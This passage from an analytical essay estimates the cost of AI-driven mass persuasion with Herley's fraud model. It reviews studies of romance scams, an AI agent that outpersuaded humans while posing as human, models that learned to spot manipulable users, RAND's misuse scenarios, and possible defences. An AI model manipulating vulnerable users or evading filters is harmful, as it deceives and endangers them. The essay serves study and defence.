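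This should reassure sceptics, but it depends on C, the cost of each attack, being greater than zero. Herley notes that when attacks cost nothing, as is nearly true of spam, the attacker has no reason to limit them. In 2012, the expensive part of advance-fee fraud was having a person write the emails, which a chatbot can now do.

### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are invented. A persuader can reach one billion users, of whom 100,000, or one in 10,000, are susceptible. Its screening test correctly identifies 80 percent of the susceptible users and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else.

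The screen finds 80,000 susceptible people. It also flags 1 percent of the other 999.9 million, which is almost 10 million people. The persuader therefore has to talk to about 10.1 million people, or 126 for each susceptible person it reaches. If a conversation costs $1 and works on 10 percent of the susceptible people and nobody else, the persuader spends about $10.1 million to gain 8,000 converts, or about $1,260 each. Without the screen, it would have to talk to all one billion people, and each convert would cost $100,000.

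The result depends heavily on how common susceptible people are. The table changes only that assumption:

| Susceptible share | People approached for each susceptible person | Cost per convert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,251 | $12,510 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 126 | $1,260 |
| 15 in 10,000 | 9 | $93 |

The first two shares match Scott Alexander's strict and loose estimates of how many people chatbots affect by accident each year. The third matches OpenAI's estimate of how many users are strongly attached to ChatGPT in a given week. Nobody knows how many people would give in to a deliberate persuader, and none of these shares measures it.

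At $1,260 each, converts would be far too expensive for winning ordinary votes. An intelligence service looking for people with access to secrets could easily afford that price, though few of the 8,000 would have such access. A price of $1 may be too low if success takes weeks of conversation, as it did with Allan Brooks. But a persuader could give up on most people after a few messages and spend its money on those who responded.

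Herley's analysis suggests two further obstacles. One is that people are vulnerable in different ways. In his example, where 1 percent of people are viable targets, splitting those targets into 20 groups that each need a separate attack cuts the share who become victims from 34 percent to about 2 percent. This is less of a problem for a chatbot, which can adapt to each user without anyone preparing a new attack.

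The other obstacle is learning whom to approach. Models trained on simulated users learned to identify the ones they could manipulate when these were 2 percent of users. In the main example above, susceptible people are 200 times rarer. A company that runs a popular chatbot would have a big advantage, because its chatbot already has long conversations with millions of people. An outsider would start with very little information.

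A persuader that needs secrecy also risks being exposed by the 10 million people it approaches by mistake. If only one in 100,000 complained to somebody who investigated, there would be 100 complaints. That would probably matter to a government or an AI company, though it might not matter to an anonymous fraudster.

### AI and romance scams

Romance-baiting scams already work much as Herley's model describes. Criminal groups, many of them based in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, befriend strangers by text over weeks or months and then draw them into fake investments. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders, most of them survivors of human trafficking. In one division of about 300 people, 87 percent worked on finding targets and winning their trust. They dropped targets who had little money, answered slowly or kept expressing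 doubts.

From late 2024 onwards, the researchers asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them said that workers used ChatGPT every day, for example to translate messages and draft replies. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. The main obstacle was that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model. The researchers expect this to change as model prices fall and police raid more compounds.

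They also tested whether an AI could build the trust itself. For a week, 22 volunteers texted with two partners they believed were human, but one was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 percent to install it, and the human partners persuaded 18 percent. Volunteers also reported trusting the AI more, and one called its company "almost addictive". They sent the AI at least 70 percent of their messages.

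The difference in compliance comes from only 22 people, ten of whom followed the AI's recommendation and four the humans'. The AI recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, so some of the difference may have come from the apps. The human partners were people from a university with six hours of training, far less practice than real scammers have had. The volunteers had also agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so the AI didn't have to get a stranger to reply, which is difficult.

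The experiment still suggests that the 10 percent success rate in the calculation is not absurdly high for a small favour, though it might be for a large one. Installing a free app is a much smaller request than handing over one's savings, and the insiders said that their bosses left getting the money to their most skilled staff. Nobody had selected the volunteers for being vulnerable. They trusted a friendly correspondent who lied about being human, which is an ordinary mistake. So a persuader who wants money may have many more possible victims than one who depends on delusions.

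### RAND's scenarios

In *Manipulating Minds*, Treyger and colleagues consider three ways chatbot-induced delusions might threaten national security. In the first, "epistemic drift", chatbots continue to reinforce delusions by accident. In the second, an adversary weaponises chatbots. The third, further in the future, involves a severely misaligned artificial general intelligence, a system of very broad ability that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

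They expect the near-term harm to come from drift, and to be limited and mostly outside key security roles. They also doubt that an adversary could easily cause delusions across a whole population. Kiplinger gives some of their reasons: the leading AI companies would probably notice such a campaign quickly, many people are not susceptible, and it is hard to turn a belief into an action. People with these delusions more commonly stop taking their medication or withdraw from others than commit violence.

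Turner's account of the RAND study includes an extreme and unlikely scenario in which one group comes to believe that it must destroy another, as in the Rwandan genocide. A slight rise in suicides, homicides and other violent crime is more plausible, and could do great damage over several years in a country as large as the United States. It would be a threat because it would harm many people, even if no one had taken control of them.

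Treyger and colleagues worry more about attacks on chosen individuals or small groups. Kiplinger mentions senior officials and those close to them, and describes a hypothetical target who believes that a chatbot is sentient and must be listened to. One intelligence officer who believed this could do more damage than thousands of people without access to anything important.

This ranking makes sense given the possible damage, but the numbers make such an attack difficult. Suppose an adversary targets 50,000 officials, among whom susceptibility is as rare as among the users in the earlier example. Only five are susceptible, and the screen finds four of them. It also flags about 500 others, some of whom will have been trained to report suspicious approaches. With a success rate of 10 percent, the adversary can expect 0.4 converts, so it will probably get none. Rare susceptibility hinders an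 adversary who needs a particular few people much more than one who can use any of a billion.

The adversary would do better if it could make its targets susceptible. Turner describes a targeted campaign that would cut an officer off from other people and encourage ever heavier use of AI. Vulnerability also changes over time, so a patient adversary might wait for a bereavement or a run of sleepless nights. But if it has that much access to an official, giving plausible bad advice may be easier and safer than causing a delusion.

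All of this rests more on judgement than on measurement. RAND's collection of cases is small, and Treyger and colleagues call the evidence "sparse and uneven". Nobody is known to have carried out an attack of this kind, so the odds of success can't be estimated from past attempts.

### Whether the people affected would be useful

Some users have already put a lot of work into helping chatbots. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez searched through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit. She found that from about April 2025, users began to report that they had "awakened" a personality in a chatbot, usually GPT-4o. They posted manifestos on its behalf, and many went on to larger projects. Some published prompts to bring out similar personas in other people's chats, or saved descriptions so that a persona could continue on another company's model. Others founded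 online communities, campaigned for AI rights or wrote texts that they hoped would become training data for future models. A few accounts ended up posting almost entirely AI-written text.

Lopez recorded 115 cases and guessed that the total was between 2,000 and tens of thousands. She thinks that most of the cases did not involve psychosis, but that most of the personas harmed their users by reinforcing false beliefs.

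Many of Lopez's users arrived at the same themes, especially spirals, recursion and AI consciousness. This answers one objection to the idea of recruitment, that people in delusional spirals all believe different things. Some users were upset to find others posting what they had taken for their own insights, and accused them of theft. Their ideas most likely matched because they had been talking to the same model. If a model can produce this much agreement without anyone intending it, whoever controls one might be able to do so deliberately.

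However, Lopez found her cases by looking for people who posted about their personas. She would have missed users who believed just as firmly but did nothing about it, so her cases can't show how often belief leads to action. The work these users did was also easy and mostly ineffective. Moderators of ordinary forums quickly removed the posts, and Lopez describes the personas' plans for replacing human civilisation as "very silly".

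It is also unclear whether anyone, or anything, was recruiting. Lopez takes seriously the possibility that the personas acted on purpose, but she thinks the behaviour most likely emerged without malice. Users often wanted to bring out a persona and then show it off. One reader compares the prompts to chain letters, which spread because they tell people to copy them. Another suggests that the users thought they were helping fellow beings in trouble, and calls this "misguided altruism". Lopez replies that the chatbots had also inflated users' sense of their own importance.

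The campaign to save GPT-4o achieved more, since OpenAI gave in within days in August 2025. Lopez points out that future models will be able to learn that the campaign worked. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model on February 13, 2026, the campaigners organised again. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users began building their own versions.

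Just before OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, only 0.1 percent of users chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). So a very small share of users can protest loudly. It's less clear that so small a share can make a company back down, because when OpenAI gave way in August 2025, GPT-4o had been the default model and many more people had been using it.

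Most of the campaigners do not seem to have been deluded. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) finds two main motives. Some people had built their work around GPT-4o, and others had become attached to it as a companion. Losing the choice of model turned individual complaints into a protest. A study of tens of thousands of the movement's posts, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), classes only 11 percent as being about collective action. The campaign is therefore evidence that attachment can move people to act in public, legally and with little personal sacrifice. The campaigners were also asking a company for something its paying customers wanted. It would be much harder to run a secret campaign for something most people opposed.

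Someone with a full delusion would probably be less useful to a persuader than these campaigners. Turner describes a 56-year-old man in Connecticut with a history of alcoholism and suicidality. ChatGPT agreed with him that his mother was trying to poison him and that food deliveries were attempts on his life. In August 2025 he killed his mother and himself. Delusions can lead to terrible acts, but no persuader chose this one, and a persuader with a plan would have had little hope of steering him.

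Less severe cases would also cause problems for a persuader. Brooks told everyone about his discovery. Ms. A, the patient who was looking for her dead brother, was in hospital within hours of her delusion taking hold. Suppose that three-quarters of the 8,000 converts in the calculation are too ill, too conspicuous or too absorbed in their own ideas to do what the persuader wants. The cost of each useful convert would rise from $1,260 to about $5,040, which many persuaders could still afford if the other 6,000 converts didn't expose the scheme.

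A sensible persuader would therefore avoid causing delusions and look for the more numerous users who are attached to a chatbot but otherwise well. If that is right, the people in delusional spirals are a poor guide to whom an AI would recruit, even though the same flattering chatbots produced both groups.

### Defences that change the sum

Some defences make each conversation less likely to succeed. If friends or relatives talked half of the would-be converts out of their new belief, the success rate would fall from 10 to 5 percent, and the AI would need twice as many conversations to gain each convert. Lopez reports that users most often recovered when a chatbot told them a lie too blatant to accept, and someone outside the chat may help them recognise such a lie sooner.

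The people a persuader would choose are the least likely to have anyone to ask for advice. Herley notes that people who consult sensible friends or family do not pursue an advance-fee email, so the fraudster never has to deal with them. Romance scammers look for lonely people and soon move the conversation to private apps. Telling the public to talk to someone they trust would therefore do more for people who were already fairly safe than for those at greater risk.

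People who have nobody else to ask can get a second opinion from another AI. This helped Brooks, and in the conspiracy experiments a second conversation that corrected false claims more than undid the effect of the first. But Lopez found that most large models would keep a persona going once a user had brought it over from ChatGPT. Pasting in a long transcript may just lead the second AI to flatter the user too, while a short, neutral question in a new chat has a better chance of helping. The choice of model also matters, as it did in the simulated-user test that 404 Media covered. No published experiment seems to have tested second opinions on people in the middle of a delusional spiral.

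Other defences make the persuader's search take more work. Herley suggests adding decoys, which look like promising victims but never give in. In the main example, the persuader already talks to about 10 million people without success, so it would take 10 million decoys to double its work. Decoys would have a greater effect on a persuader with a better screen. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of people, one million convincing decoys would nearly double its work. Decoys can also record what the persuader tells them, so even a few might be enough to expose a campaign.

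Companies can look for campaigns by monitoring how people use their models. According to Futurism's *Psychosis Epidemic*, Anthropic studied 1.5 million Claude conversations with an automated tool called Clio and found patterns that occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. A persuader who wants many people to hold the same belief has to keep promoting it, which could produce a similarly detectable pattern. But the same themes can also spread without a campaign, as they did among Lopez's users, so a company would still have to find out where they came from.

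Checking messages one at a time is unlikely to work. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations and ran them through three widely used safety filters. One filter flagged 98 percent of a comparison set of tax scams, in which the scammer makes threats and demands. None correctly identified any of the romance-baiting conversations, because the messages were friendly and supportive. The researchers recommend software that follows a whole relationship and looks for signs such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of money.

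Monitoring could stop an outsider who depends on a large company's chatbot, but not the company itself or a persuader who runs an openly available model on their own computers. In those cases, somebody outside the conversation has to notice what is happening. RAND recommends that doctors ask patients about heavy chatbot use, which would give even people who live alone someone who might notice, provided they still see a doctor.
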